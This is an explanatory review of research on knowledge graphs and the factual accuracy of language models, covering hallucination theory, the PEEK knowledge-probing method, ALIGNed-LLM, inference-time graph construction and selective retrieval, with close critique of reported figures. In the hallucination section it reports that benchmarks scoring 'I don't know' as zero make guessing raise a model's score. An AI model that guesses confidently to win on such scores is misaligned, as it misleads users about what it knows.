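# Knowledge graphs and the factual accuracy of large language models: PEEK, ALIGNed-LLM and graph construction at inference time

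## Knowledge graphs and factual errors in language models

A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things, and a person can read, check and replace each fact separately. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, store facts across billions of numerical weights learned from text. Nobody can look up a single fact in those weights, and a model writes just as smoothly when it gets a fact wrong. Researchers have therefore tried using graphs to find out which facts a model lacks, to train facts into it, and to give it facts while it answers a question.

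### Triples and the public graphs

The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, one fact in the form subject, relation, object. Four triples already make a small graph:

- (Santiago, capital of, Chile)
- (Chile, borders, Peru)
- (Lima, capital of, Peru)
- (Machu Picchu, located in, Peru)

The places are the graph's entities, or nodes, and the relations are the labelled links between them. Researchers call a question like "What is the capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands?" multi-hop because no single triple answers it. The answer takes two links, one joining Machu Picchu to Peru and one joining Peru to Lima. Links have a direction, since "is the capital of" holds from Santiago to Chile but not the reverse. A missing link is little proof that a relation doesn't exist. For example, these four triples omit Chile's border with Argentina.

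The current use of the phrase "knowledge graph" dates from 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, a long tutorial, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) note that the definition remains contentious. They define a knowledge graph broadly, as a graph of data meant to gather and convey knowledge of the real world. Some graphs also contain rules, such as "all capitals are cities". If a graph records Santiago as a capital, a program can use this rule to add the triple that Santiago is a city.

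Research on factual errors repeatedly uses three public graphs: Wikidata, DBpedia and YAGO. Volunteers write and edit Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that began in 2012 and now has over 120 million items, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Wikidata & Wikibase*. The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, reported that about a third of Wikidata's items have been records of scholarly articles, which are now in a separate graph. Software builds most of DBpedia by extracting facts from the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages. YAGO takes facts about individual things from Wikidata, fits them into a tidier scheme of classes and discards those that break its logical rules.

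Knowledge graphs trade off size against consistency. In *YAGO 4.5*, Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2023) counted around 1.4 billion facts in Wikidata and 132 million in their own cleaned version. They also found 47 pairs of Wikidata classes in which each class was a subclass of the other, such as "method" and "technique". DBpedia's extraction favours coverage over precision, and its facts don't include dates of validity. A triple can therefore be wrong or out of date.

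### Why a fluent answer can be false

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

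Their explanation is statistical. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, whereas nothing in the rest of the world's text helps to work out one person's birthday. To make this precise, they turn the language model into a classifier that sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's rate of false output then has a floor:

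err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after the first stage of training. For birthdays the ratio is only 1/364, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must also produce false ones. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from that first stage should therefore hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give that answer zero, the same as a wrong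 one, so guessing improves the model's expected score.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. References were more accurate on topics with a larger literature. Among 16 models of known size, model size and literature size together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

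A wrong answer from a language model is weak evidence that the fact is missing from its weights, even when the fact is rare. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the passage leading up to it, could either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four further questions without the passage, varied in wording and direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third when they did not reason before answering. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since one correct answer was enough for storage while knowledge required four. The definitions less easily explain the difference between rare and popular facts. For Gemini-3-Pro, the two groups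 differed by 5 percentage points in storage and by 21 in recall of what it had stored.

The form of the question also matters, which complicates any probe (a procedure that tests whether a model knows a given fact). In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT 5.4 about basketball scores from around 2013. The model produced the right score half the time, but when it was shown a score, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

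Facts also change after the training text is written, and retraining does not simply overwrite the old version. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and then retrained them on sentences with a different answer. The models began to give the new answer, but they still said yes when asked whether the old one was correct, presumably because they had not been trained on any sentence saying it was false.

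Finally, a model can mix up one fact with another. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the country influenced the answer more than the profession did. They then trained models from scratch on artificial data in which one pattern was between 2 and 100 times as common as a competing one. The rate at which the common answer displaced the rare one rose linearly with the logarithm of that ratio. It also rose with model size, which seems to conflict with the better recall of large models in the study by Smith and colleagues. However, that study measured the accuracy of whole references, while this one measured how often a common answer displaces a rare one when their questions share most of their words.

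Similar names cause the same problem. Nishat, Coletta and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy*, report a case from a European central bank, with the names disguised. A model asked who ultimately controlled a bank answered AlphaCorp, but BetaCorp controls AlphaCorp. They attribute the error to outdated training data, though the model had no access to the bank's ownership records and may never have been trained on the fact. Further training on those records did not fix the error, because the model then confused BetaCorp with a subsidiary called Beta Corp Spa.

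### Correct, supported and used

A right answer from a model that has been given a fact from a graph does not prove that the fact helped, although supplying facts this way seems an obvious remedy for all of these errors. Kazakhstan renamed its capital Nur-Sultan in 2019 and went back to the name Astana in 2022. Suppose a model receives a graph with the outdated triple (Nur-Sultan, capital of, Kazakhstan) and then has to name the capital. The graph supports the incorrect answer, "Nur-Sultan", and not the correct one, "Astana".

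If the graph is updated, "Astana" is both correct and supported, but the model may still have produced it from memory without using the graph. Whether the model used the evidence is a causal question, so an experimenter can investigate it only by changing the evidence and observing the answer. If the model still answers "Astana" when the triple is missing or names Almaty, it did not need the graph for that question. This test is imperfect because a model might use a plausible triple but not use an absurd one.

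### Embeddings, retrieval and measures

An embedding is a list of numbers representing a sentence, an entity or a relation. Related items should have similar lists, so the lists for Lima and Santiago should be closer together than those for Lima and a trombone. A knowledge-graph embedding is trained on triples such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile). TransE, a common method, adjusts the numbers until the list for Santiago plus the list for "capital of" is close to the list for Chile.

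Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching outside material and giving it to the model before it answers. For example, a program might find an encyclopedia paragraph on Machu Picchu and place it above the user's question. GraphRAG is the variant in which the material is a graph, and it is also the name of one particular system.

Four measures recur in the experiments.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
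|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | Share of answers identical to the reference answer | With "Romeo and Juliet" as the reference, "Shakespeare's Romeo and Juliet" scores zero |
| Accuracy judged by a model | Share of answers that a second language model marks as correct | The judge accepts "Shakespeare's Romeo and Juliet" |
| AUC | Probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 50% is chance | At 80%, a fact the model knows outranks one it does not know in four pairs out of five |
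| Graph recall | Share of questions or required facts for which the correct information appears in the graph given to the model | The right answer appears in 40 of 100 graphs, so recall is 40% |

Accuracy can be misleading when most facts in a test have the same label, and AUC avoids this problem. If a model knows 90% of the facts, a classifier that always predicts "known" is right 90% of the time without having learned anything, but its AUC is 50%.

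Grading answers with a judge instead of by exact match can change a score considerably. In *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instructed their judge to accept paraphrases and partial answers and to mark an answer wrong only when it clearly contradicted the facts. On one question set, GPT-4o scored 67.6% with the judge and 45.0% by exact match. Graph recall measures only whether the evidence was available. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3 reached 64.8% judged accuracy, while its graphs contained the right answer 54.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that the model was drawing on memory, though some of it may come from the lenient judge.

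That question set was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs. SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions with one checkable answer each, collected to expose GPT-4's weaknesses. WebQSP pairs ordinary questions with the link or links that lead to the answer in Freebase, an older public graph. ComplexWebQuestions, also built on Freebase, adds conditions and comparisons to such questions. Mintaka is a multilingual set of questions that ask for counts, comparisons, superlatives and multi-hop answers, and researchers use it with Wikidata. Freebase closed in 2015, so reference answers based on it can be out of date.

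### Where the three methods act

*Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how graphs can help language models, groups methods by when they use the graph. Developers can add the graph's facts to the training text, build the graph into the model's design, attach it to an already trained model with some extra training, supply it with the question, or check finished answers against it.

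*Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents PEEK (Proxy Embeddings to Estimate Knowledge), a method for measuring what a language model knows without changing the model. The researchers question the model about a sample of facts, many of them triples from DBpedia and YAGO. They then train a small predictor on embeddings of those facts to estimate which other facts the model would get right, without questioning it further.

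ALIGNed-LLM, a method by Nishat and colleagues, changes both the language model and its input. A small trained network called a projection layer converts the graph embedding of the relevant entity into a vector that the model processes alongside the words. The input never includes the graph's triples as text. Training first adjusts only the projection layer, then adjusts it together with part of the language model.

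Wu and colleagues' method builds a knowledge graph at inference time without changing the model's weights. The model drafts a few triples from the question and extends them using its parametric knowledge. It then corrects or expands them with results from Wikipedia and Google Search, and answers from the finished graph.

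## PEEK: predicting which facts a model knows

Testing a language model on every fact in DBP100k, a large graph drawn from DBpedia, would take at least one query for each of its 697,572 facts. Sharma and colleagues designed PEEK to predict which facts the model knows, using its answers on a small sample.

### From a triple to a prediction

The triple (Sathaar, birthPlace, Kerala) records where an Indian actor was born. Language models and most embedding models take sentences as input, so the researchers wrote a template by hand for each relation type. The template for birthPlace turns this triple into "Kerala is the birth place of Sathaar." DBP100k has 470 relation types, and YAGO310, a graph drawn from YAGO, has 37.

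If the fact belongs to the sample, the researchers ask the language model whether the sentence is true, and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate embedding model produces an embedding of the same sentence, E(f). PEEK multiplies each of its numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score(f) = W · E(f)

Here f is the fact and W is the list of weights. The sigmoid function σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the language model knows the fact. Training adjusts W until these probabilities match the recorded 1s and 0s as closely as possible.

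For a fact outside the sample, PEEK needs only the embedding and the weights. If the score for the sentence about Sathaar were 1.5, the sigmoid would give 0.82 and PEEK would predict that the model knows the fact. If a score is below zero, the probability is under 0.5 and PEEK predicts "not known". The researchers list the Sathaar fact among those their predictor classified correctly for GPT-4o.

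A sentence embedding contains no direct information about GPT-4o, but Sharma and colleagues expect the method to work because embedding models learn from much of the same web text as language models, and several of the newest start from a language model's weights. The researchers also tuned the embedding models themselves by adding small trainable matrices (low-rank tuning), but on a 1% sample of DBP100k this did no better than training W alone.

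### Four ways to find out what a model knows

The predictor learns whatever the sample's labels measure, and the researchers produced those labels with four different probes.

The yes/no probe asks whether a statement is true or whether it is false, choosing the word at random each time. This protects against a model that says "yes" to everything, since such a model would be right only half the time. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is binary cross-entropy:

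L = −Σ [ y · log σ(W·E(f)) + (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(W·E(f))) ]

The sum runs over the facts in the training set, and y is the recorded 1 or 0. The loss is higher for confident mistakes. If the model got a fact wrong, a predicted 99% chance that the fact was known adds 4.6 to the loss, whereas a 50% prediction adds 0.7.

The logit probe uses the same question but records how strongly the model favours the correct word. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word before converting all the scores into probabilities. This probe can distinguish a weak "yes" from a strong one, but it requires access to the model's scores.

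The activation probe gives the model only the sentence and records one layer's activations at the last word. The researchers train a linear classifier on these activations to separate true facts from false ones. They make the false facts by replacing a triple's object with another entity. PEEK has to predict this classifier's score, which can be high even when the model would answer a question about the fact wrongly.

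For these two probes the target is a number rather than a label, and the researchers use a distillation loss:

L = −Σ σ(p/T) · log σ(W·E(f)/T)

Here p is the recorded value and T is a "temperature" that makes differences between the values smaller. The paper omits the minus sign from both losses, which minimisation requires. The distillation formula also seems incomplete. Even with the minus sign, it is lowest when the predictor gives every fact the highest possible score, whatever p is, so the working version presumably has a second term, as the cross-entropy loss does.

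The fourth probe checks facts in text that the model writes freely. It reuses data from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which models wrote biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. An evaluator then retrieved five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and judged whether they supported the statement. Sharma and colleagues use the labels that ChatGPT assigned in this way, with 1 for supported statements and 0 for unsupported ones, to train PEEK with cross-entropy.

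Free generation, unlike the yes/no probe, tests only the statements a model produces, so facts it leaves out never enter the data. The statements labelled 0 are also mostly false, whereas every statement in the main yes/no experiment comes from the graph and counts as true. An embedding model that can partly tell true statements from false ones could therefore do well on biographies without capturing anything specific to the language model that wrote them.

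### Results on DBpedia and YAGO

For the main experiment, Sharma and colleagues drew a 0.1% sample from each graph and used 80% of it for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They applied the yes/no probe to three models from 2024 (Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o), then repeated the test on the two GPT models with an instruction to reason step by step. They compared six sentence embedders (MPNET, NVE2, GIST, Linq, GTE and MXBAI) and ULTRA, a network that embeds triples using the structure of the graph.

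The baselines were a classifier that always predicts the more common label, random guessing, and a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, for which the researchers took the best result from three layers. They used Llama's hidden states even when predicting what GPT-4o knows, so for the GPT models this baseline is another proxy and doesn't measure the model's own internal state.

Linq had the best average rank on YAGO310 and the second best on DBP100k, after NVE2. The table shows Linq's results without step-by-step reasoning alongside those of ULTRA and two of the baselines. Each pair of figures gives AUC and accuracy, in percent.

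| Graph and model | Majority accuracy | Llama hidden states | Linq | ULTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBP100k, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.23 | 60.70 / 73.45 | 64.53 / 73.45 | 58.58 / 80.80 |
| DBP100k, GPT-4o-mini | 66.67 | 61.67 / 66.10 | 85.12 / 91.09 | 66.32 / 88.73 |
| DBP100k, GPT-4o | 69.49 | 58.59 / 73.45 | 82.01 / 88.11 | 60.08 / 71.62 |
| YAGO310, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.00 | 59.33 / 67.55 | 69.16 / 65.18 | 56.17 / 64.33 |
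| YAGO310, GPT-4o-mini | 52.89 | 79.67 / 70.25 | 82.75 / 68.60 | 75.44 / 65.29 |
| YAGO310, GPT-4o | 51.24 | 66.51 / 59.50 | 64.05 / 60.33 | 62.79 / 58.68 |

The headline result is 91% accuracy on DBP100k for GPT-4o-mini. Results on YAGO310 are less encouraging. For GPT-4o, the best embedder, Linq, reached 60.33% accuracy, nine percentage points above the majority baseline. The GPT models' percentages on this graph are consistent with a test set of 121 facts, so Linq was correct on 73 facts, the majority baseline on 62 and the hidden-state baseline on 72. With so few facts, an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of almost nine points either way. The hidden-state baseline also had a higher AUC for GPT-4o than any embedder, and its average rank on YAGO310 was second only to Linq's.

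YAGO310 may be harder partly because a larger share of its test entities never appeared in the training set (209 of 230, compared with 191 of 347 for DBP100k). When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, Linq's AUC on YAGO310 rose from 64% to 78% and its accuracy rose to 70.25%, compared with a majority baseline of 60.33%. Perhaps reasoning removes some careless errors, which would be hard to predict from the content of a fact.

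The researchers left false facts out of the main experiment because a triple missing from the graph may still be true. In a further test, they added one or ten false facts for each true one. AUC usually rose, which they attribute to the growing imbalance between labels.

On the biographies, the best embedder for each language model reached an AUC between 80% for ChatGPT and 90% for Alpaca, an early open model. Linq again ranked first overall. Simply recognising famous people could raise a predictor's score considerably, because Min and colleagues found that the accuracy of ChatGPT's biographies fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer.

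The biography labels are also imperfect. Min and colleagues compared ChatGPT's judgements with those of human annotators using F1, a score that falls when the evaluator misses unsupported statements or flags supported ones. ChatGPT's F1 was 87.5% for biographies by InstructGPT and 80.2% for those by ChatGPT, and it mostly erred by accepting unsupported statements. Wikipedia's omissions cause the opposite error. Of 30 "unsupported" statements about little-known people, three had support elsewhere on the web.

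Predicting a model's confidence proved harder than predicting its answers. With the logit probe on Llama-3.1-8B, the best embedder had an average error of 2.36 logits on DBP100k and 1.64 on YAGO310. If the scores of all other words stay the same, an error of 2.36 changes the odds of the correct word about tenfold. Errors for the activation probe were below 0.6, but its values are on a smaller scale, so the two probes' errors aren't comparable. The researchers give no baseline for either probe, such as the error from always predicting the average, so the results show which embedders do better than others but not how well any of them predicts confidence.

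### Identical accuracies on DBP100k

Several accuracies behind the headline result are suspiciously alike. When predicting what Llama-3.1-8B knows, GIST, Linq, GTE and MXBAI all have an accuracy of 73.45%, though their AUCs range from 51% to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini, GIST, GTE and MXBAI all have an accuracy of 90.42%, with AUCs between 72% and 82%.

This pattern would arise if each predictor gave the same answer for every fact. Accuracy depends only on whether each score is above or below the cut-off. If all the scores are above it, accuracy equals the share of facts the model knows, whichever embedder is used. AUC depends on the order of the scores, so it can still differ between embedders.

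The DBP100k baselines complicate this explanation. Their percentages all fit a test set of 177 facts. For example, the majority baseline's 67.23% for Llama-3.1-8B is 119 facts and its 66.67% for GPT-4o-mini is 118. The test set's 347 distinct entities are consistent with that size, because 347 entities require at least 174 facts. (A tenth of a 0.1% sample would be only about 70 facts, so the actual split probably differed from the one described.)

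A predictor that always gives the more common answer should match the majority baseline exactly, but 73.45% and 90.42% are both higher. On the same test set of 177 facts, 130 facts would give 73.45%, but no whole number of facts would give 90.42%, since 160 would give 90.40% and 161 would give 90.96%. Averaging a few repeated runs would not produce 90.42% either.

The one-answer explanation therefore works only if the embedders were tested on a different set from the baselines, with a different mix of labels. The tables don't show whether they were. If so, always giving one answer would score 90.42% on the embedders' test set. Comparing Linq's 91% with the 66.67% majority baseline would then be misleading, because its advantage would shrink to less than one percentage point. Otherwise, three or four embedders made exactly the same number of errors by chance, which seems unlikely.

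StableLM, another early open model, is a clearer case from the biographies. Three embedders share an accuracy of 83.72% on it. Min and colleagues estimated that only about 17% of StableLM's statements were supported, so always predicting "unsupported" would be right about 83% of the time. The best embedder did only slightly better, at 86.05%, but its AUC of 87% suggests that it could still rank the statements well.

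AUC is therefore the better measure of PEEK's performance, and by AUC the best sentence embedders predict the GPT models' answers on DBP100k much better than chance. But if the test sets differed, the embedders' lead over the hidden-state baseline is uncertain on both measures.

The labels also changed with the sample. GPT-4o answered 66.45% of questions correctly in the 0.1% sample of DBP100k but only 39.69% in the 1% sample, a gap too large to be chance at these sample sizes. Sharma and colleagues tried to keep the relation types in proportion, but about 700 facts cannot represent 470 types accurately, so the smaller sample may contain a different mix of easy and hard relations. They did check the predictor's stability on Llama-3.1-8B, where changing the sample size moved AUC by at most 5% and accuracy by at most 10%.

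### Why the graph network does poorly

ULTRA had the worst average rank of the seven embedding models on both graphs, even though it is the only one that uses the graph's structure. It performs well at filling in missing links, the task Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) designed it for in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. Given a subject and a relation, it ranks the entities that could complete the triple.

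ULTRA builds a second graph in which each node is a type of relation, and two nodes are linked if their relations meet at an entity. For example, "authored" ends at a book and "genre" starts from one, so ULTRA connects the end of the first to the start of the second. It uses these links to compute a representation of each relation, then passes information along the links of the original graph to score the candidate entities. Since ULTRA doesn't use the names of entities or relations, it can work on graphs it wasn't trained on. Galkin and colleagues tested it on dozens of new graphs, where on average it did better than the best published models trained on each graph separately.

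Sharma and colleagues conclude from ULTRA's weak results that language models do not learn facts the way a path-based graph network does. Two simpler explanations are at least as plausible. ULTRA is not given names, so it has no information about how often people write about Kerala or Sathaar, except insofar as famous entities have more links. It was also trained to distinguish links that exist from links that don't, and every triple in the main experiment exists, so its weak results reflect its training more than how language models store facts.

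### The failure on Llama-3.3-70B

All seven embedding models failed to predict Llama-3.3-70B's answers, with AUCs close to 50% on both graphs. Llama itself answered only 51–52% of the yes/no questions correctly. Sharma and colleagues describe these results as spurious and compare the task to predicting a random number generator. However, the hidden-state baseline had an AUC of 67% on DBP100k, so the answers were probably not entirely random.

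The design of the yes/no probe suggests another explanation. Suppose Llama-3.3-70B tended to say "yes" both when asked whether a statement was true and when asked whether it was false. It would be right about half the time, and the random choice of wording would determine which answers were right. An embedder receives only the statement, not the question's wording, so it could not predict the result. Hidden states could predict it if they came from the full question. The same problem would affect the other language models to a lesser degree, whenever their answers depended on the wording.

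A recording error is also possible, because the accuracy reported for Llama-3.3-70B is identical to two decimal places in the 0.1% and 1% samples of each graph. Such a match is unlikely when one sample is ten times the size of the other.

### Faulty facts counted as ignorance

PEEK treats every triple in the graph as true, so it counts a model as ignorant when the model correctly rejects a false one. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Local Government Act 2000 is the name of a leader from Folkestone and Hythe." Folkestone and Hythe is a district in south-east England whose council has a leader and a cabinet, a system that the Local Government Act 2000 introduced. DBpedia's software probably picked up a link to the act from the part of the Wikipedia summary box that describes the council's leadership. A model that calls the sentence false is right, but the yes/no probe records a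 0 and the predictor learns that the model lacks this "fact".

Templates cause a similar problem when the triple is correct. "Biddeford is a type of city" presumably comes from a triple recording that Biddeford, in Maine, is a city. A model that knows this might still reject the sentence, because Biddeford is a city, not a type of city. Both sentences appear in a short list of facts for which the Linq predictor was wrong about GPT-4o, so these faulty sentences lowered PEEK's measured accuracy.

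Badly worded templates can also make PEEK look better than it is. If a language model rejects many sentences built from one such template, the predictor can learn to recognise the template's wording. It would then correctly predict many 0s that don't reflect missing knowledge. A baseline that predicts the most common label for each relation type would help measure this effect by showing how much of PEEK's accuracy comes from the relation alone.

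Even with a sound sentence, the yes/no probe is a narrow test of knowledge. It tests whether a model recognises a fact, which Davidson and colleagues found easier than recalling it, and a model can answer a single question correctly by guessing.

### Hard facts and model-specific gaps

A high AUC does not show whether PEEK has learned something about one particular model or only which facts are hard for language models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Masked by Consensus*. They asked three open models of similar size (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) questions from sets including Mintaka and HotpotQA, and trained linear classifiers to predict from the question alone whether each model would answer correctly. The classifiers used hidden states from the model answering the question, hidden states from one of the other two models, or the output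 of a separate embedding model.

On the full sets of factual questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness only slightly better than the embedding model did, and for two of the three models they did no better than another model's hidden states. This supports PEEK's basic idea. However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions, so a classifier that had learned which questions Gemma could answer would also do well at predicting which ones Llama could.

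Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Every classifier predicted accuracy less well on these questions, but those using a model's own hidden states now consistently did better than those using external ones. The advantage was modest, and it did not appear for mathematics problems.

They also reduced the questions to only names and nouns. Classifiers trained on hidden states from these stripped versions kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Much of the signal therefore seems to come from how familiar the people, places and topics are, which a sentence embedding can capture as well as a language model can.

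Other studies of correctness prediction disagree about how much a model's own internal state adds. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that the strength of the predicting model mattered more than whether it was predicting its own answers. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on a model's own activations did better than methods without access to them. Ashuach and colleagues' explanation, that agreement between models hides a small signal found only in a model's own internal state, can account for part of this disagreement.

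A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that PEEK can find gaps peculiar to one model. One could test this directly by training the weights on GPT-4o-mini's answers and using them to predict GPT-4o's. If they did as well as weights trained on GPT-4o's own answers, the predictor would be measuring how difficult facts are for models in general.

### The case for cheap screening

Sharma and colleagues cannot fully explain why some embedders do better than others. Some embedders' training data may include text written by GPT models, and Linq's does include text generated by language models. In that case, part of the agreement between embedder and language model would come from shared training material. The researchers did not test fill-in-the-blank or multiple-choice questions. All their facts come from Wikipedia, and they expect that specialised fields might need embedding models trained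 for the purpose. They don't recommend any one embedder for every dataset.

The main advantage claimed for PEEK is scale. Before releasing a model, developers could screen a large database for facts the model seems to lack, then correct those gaps. PEEK needs only the model's answers on the sample, so it can be used on commercial models such as GPT-4o without access to their internals. The embeddings can be reused, so screening a second language model requires only new sample answers and new weights.

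How much compute PEEK saves depends on the models involved. NVE2, Linq and GTE, the three best sentence embedders on DBP100k, are built on language models with about seven billion weights. Running one of them over a database probably takes much less compute than querying GPT-4o for every fact, but not obviously less than asking Llama-3.1-8B a yes/no question directly. MPNET uses an older and smaller design, but its AUC for GPT-4o-mini on DBP100k was 73%, compared with 85% for Linq.

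The effect of a mistake also depends on how PEEK is used. If developers use it to choose which facts to check next, a wrong prediction that a fact is missing wastes one query. Sharma and colleagues also suggest using it in retrieval-augmented generation, to shorten the input by leaving out facts the model already knows. There, a wrong prediction that a fact is known would cause a needed fact to be left out.

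## Whether finding knowledge gaps helps to correct them

Finding out which facts a language model lacks doesn't make it more accurate unless someone acts on the result. Developers could retrieve outside material only for the missing facts, train the model further on those facts (fine-tuning), or train it to decline questions about them. Sharma and colleagues suggest these uses for PEEK, as well as choosing which facts to edit in a model's weights, but they tested none of them. Other researchers have tested retrieval, fine-tuning and refusal, using different estimates of what a model knows.

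### Retrieving only when the model seems not to know

Retrieving material for every question takes a lot of computation, and irrelevant passages can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 methods for deciding when to retrieve. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of six question sets, with Wikipedia as the outside source, and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Most methods estimate the model's uncertainty, for example by measuring how much several sampled answers to the same question differ. A classifier then uses the estimate to decide whether to search.

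The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column is the average number of searches per question for the best uncertainty method.

| Question set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Best uncertainty method | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 0.28 |
| Natural Questions | 44.6 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 0.81 |
| SQuAD | 17.6 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 0.96 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 0.98 |
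| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 0.99 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 0.99 |

On TriviaQA, selective retrieval did better than either fixed policy while searching on only 28% of the questions. It beat never retrieving by 13 questions out of 500, but the researchers chose the best method for each set using that set's results, which slightly inflates the lead. On the multi-hop sets, the method searched almost every time, so it saved very little. Selective retrieval seems worthwhile mainly when the model already knows many of the answers.

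A system can also answer accurately even if it identifies knowledge gaps poorly. DRAGIN, which searches whenever the model is unsure of an important word, had the highest accuracy on TriviaQA (66.6%), but it was poor at separating questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't. It made about four calls to the language model per question, compared with 1.3 for the best uncertainty method, so its accuracy may have come from repeated searching.

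Unlike the uncertainty methods, PEEK could be used in such a system before the language model attempts an answer. But PEEK scores complete facts, and a question leaves out the part of the fact that answers it. If a search has to supply the candidate facts, PEEK can shorten the model's input, but the system still has to run the search.

### Knowledge homophily

Knowledge homophily is the tendency of a language model to know similar amounts about entities that are linked in a graph. If the tendency is strong, testing some entities would help to predict where the other gaps are. Sahu, Qi and colleagues measured it in two 2025 papers, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* and *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*. They used three graphs of general facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, one about drugs, genes and diseases, and one about US politics. They turned each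 triple into a sentence and asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whether it was true or false, scoring "True" as 1 and "False" as 0.

An entity's knowledgeability is the mean score of the triples it appears in:

K(v) = (1/|T(v)|) · Σ K(t)

Here T(v) is the set of triples that contain entity v, and K(t) is the score of triple t. The entity's homophily is one minus the mean difference between its knowledgeability and that of its neighbours:

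H(v) = 1 − (1/|N(v)|) · Σ |K(v) − K(u)|

N(v) is the set of entities linked to v, and the sum runs over each neighbour u in that set.

For example, the triples (Santiago, capital of, Chile), (Chile, borders, Peru) and (Lima, capital of, Peru) join four nodes in a row. Suppose a model accepts the sentences about Santiago and the border but rejects the one about Lima.

| Entity | Scores of its triples | Knowledgeability | Differences from neighbours | Homophily |
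|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chile | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Peru | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lima | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average homophily of this graph is 0.69. In the real graphs, the most common values were around 0.8. These values mean little on their own, because unrelated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give an average homophily of 0.67. Sahu and colleagues therefore also compared each entity with randomly chosen ones, and found that true neighbours were more alike.

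Part of this similarity comes from the formula, though. Two linked entities share at least one triple, and its score counts towards both of them. In the example, the triple about Santiago determines all of Santiago's score and half of Chile's. Linked entities, especially those with few triples, would therefore be more alike than random pairs even if a model answered "True" or "False" at random. The researchers could measure this effect by shuffling the model's answers among the triples and recalculating homophily.

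To predict the scores of untested entities, Sahu and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which combines information about each entity with information about its neighbours. They gave it embeddings of the entities' names and measured its performance as one minus the average error. The best networks' performance ranged from 78% on the political graph to 87% on CoDEx-S, a small graph drawn from Wikidata. An ordinary neural network with the same embeddings but no information about links between entities achieved between 76% and 86%, and on each graph the links added only one to three percentage points. Sahu and colleagues don't report the performance of predicting the average score for every entity, which might already be quite high on graphs where most entities score close to 1.

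### Choosing facts for fine-tuning

Sahu and colleagues used the predictions to choose training facts. They set a budget for each graph (4,000 triples in the later paper) and used a fifth of it for facts about randomly chosen entities. They tested the language model on these facts and trained the graph network on the results. They filled the rest with facts about the entities for which the network predicted the largest gaps in the model's knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on randomly chosen facts.

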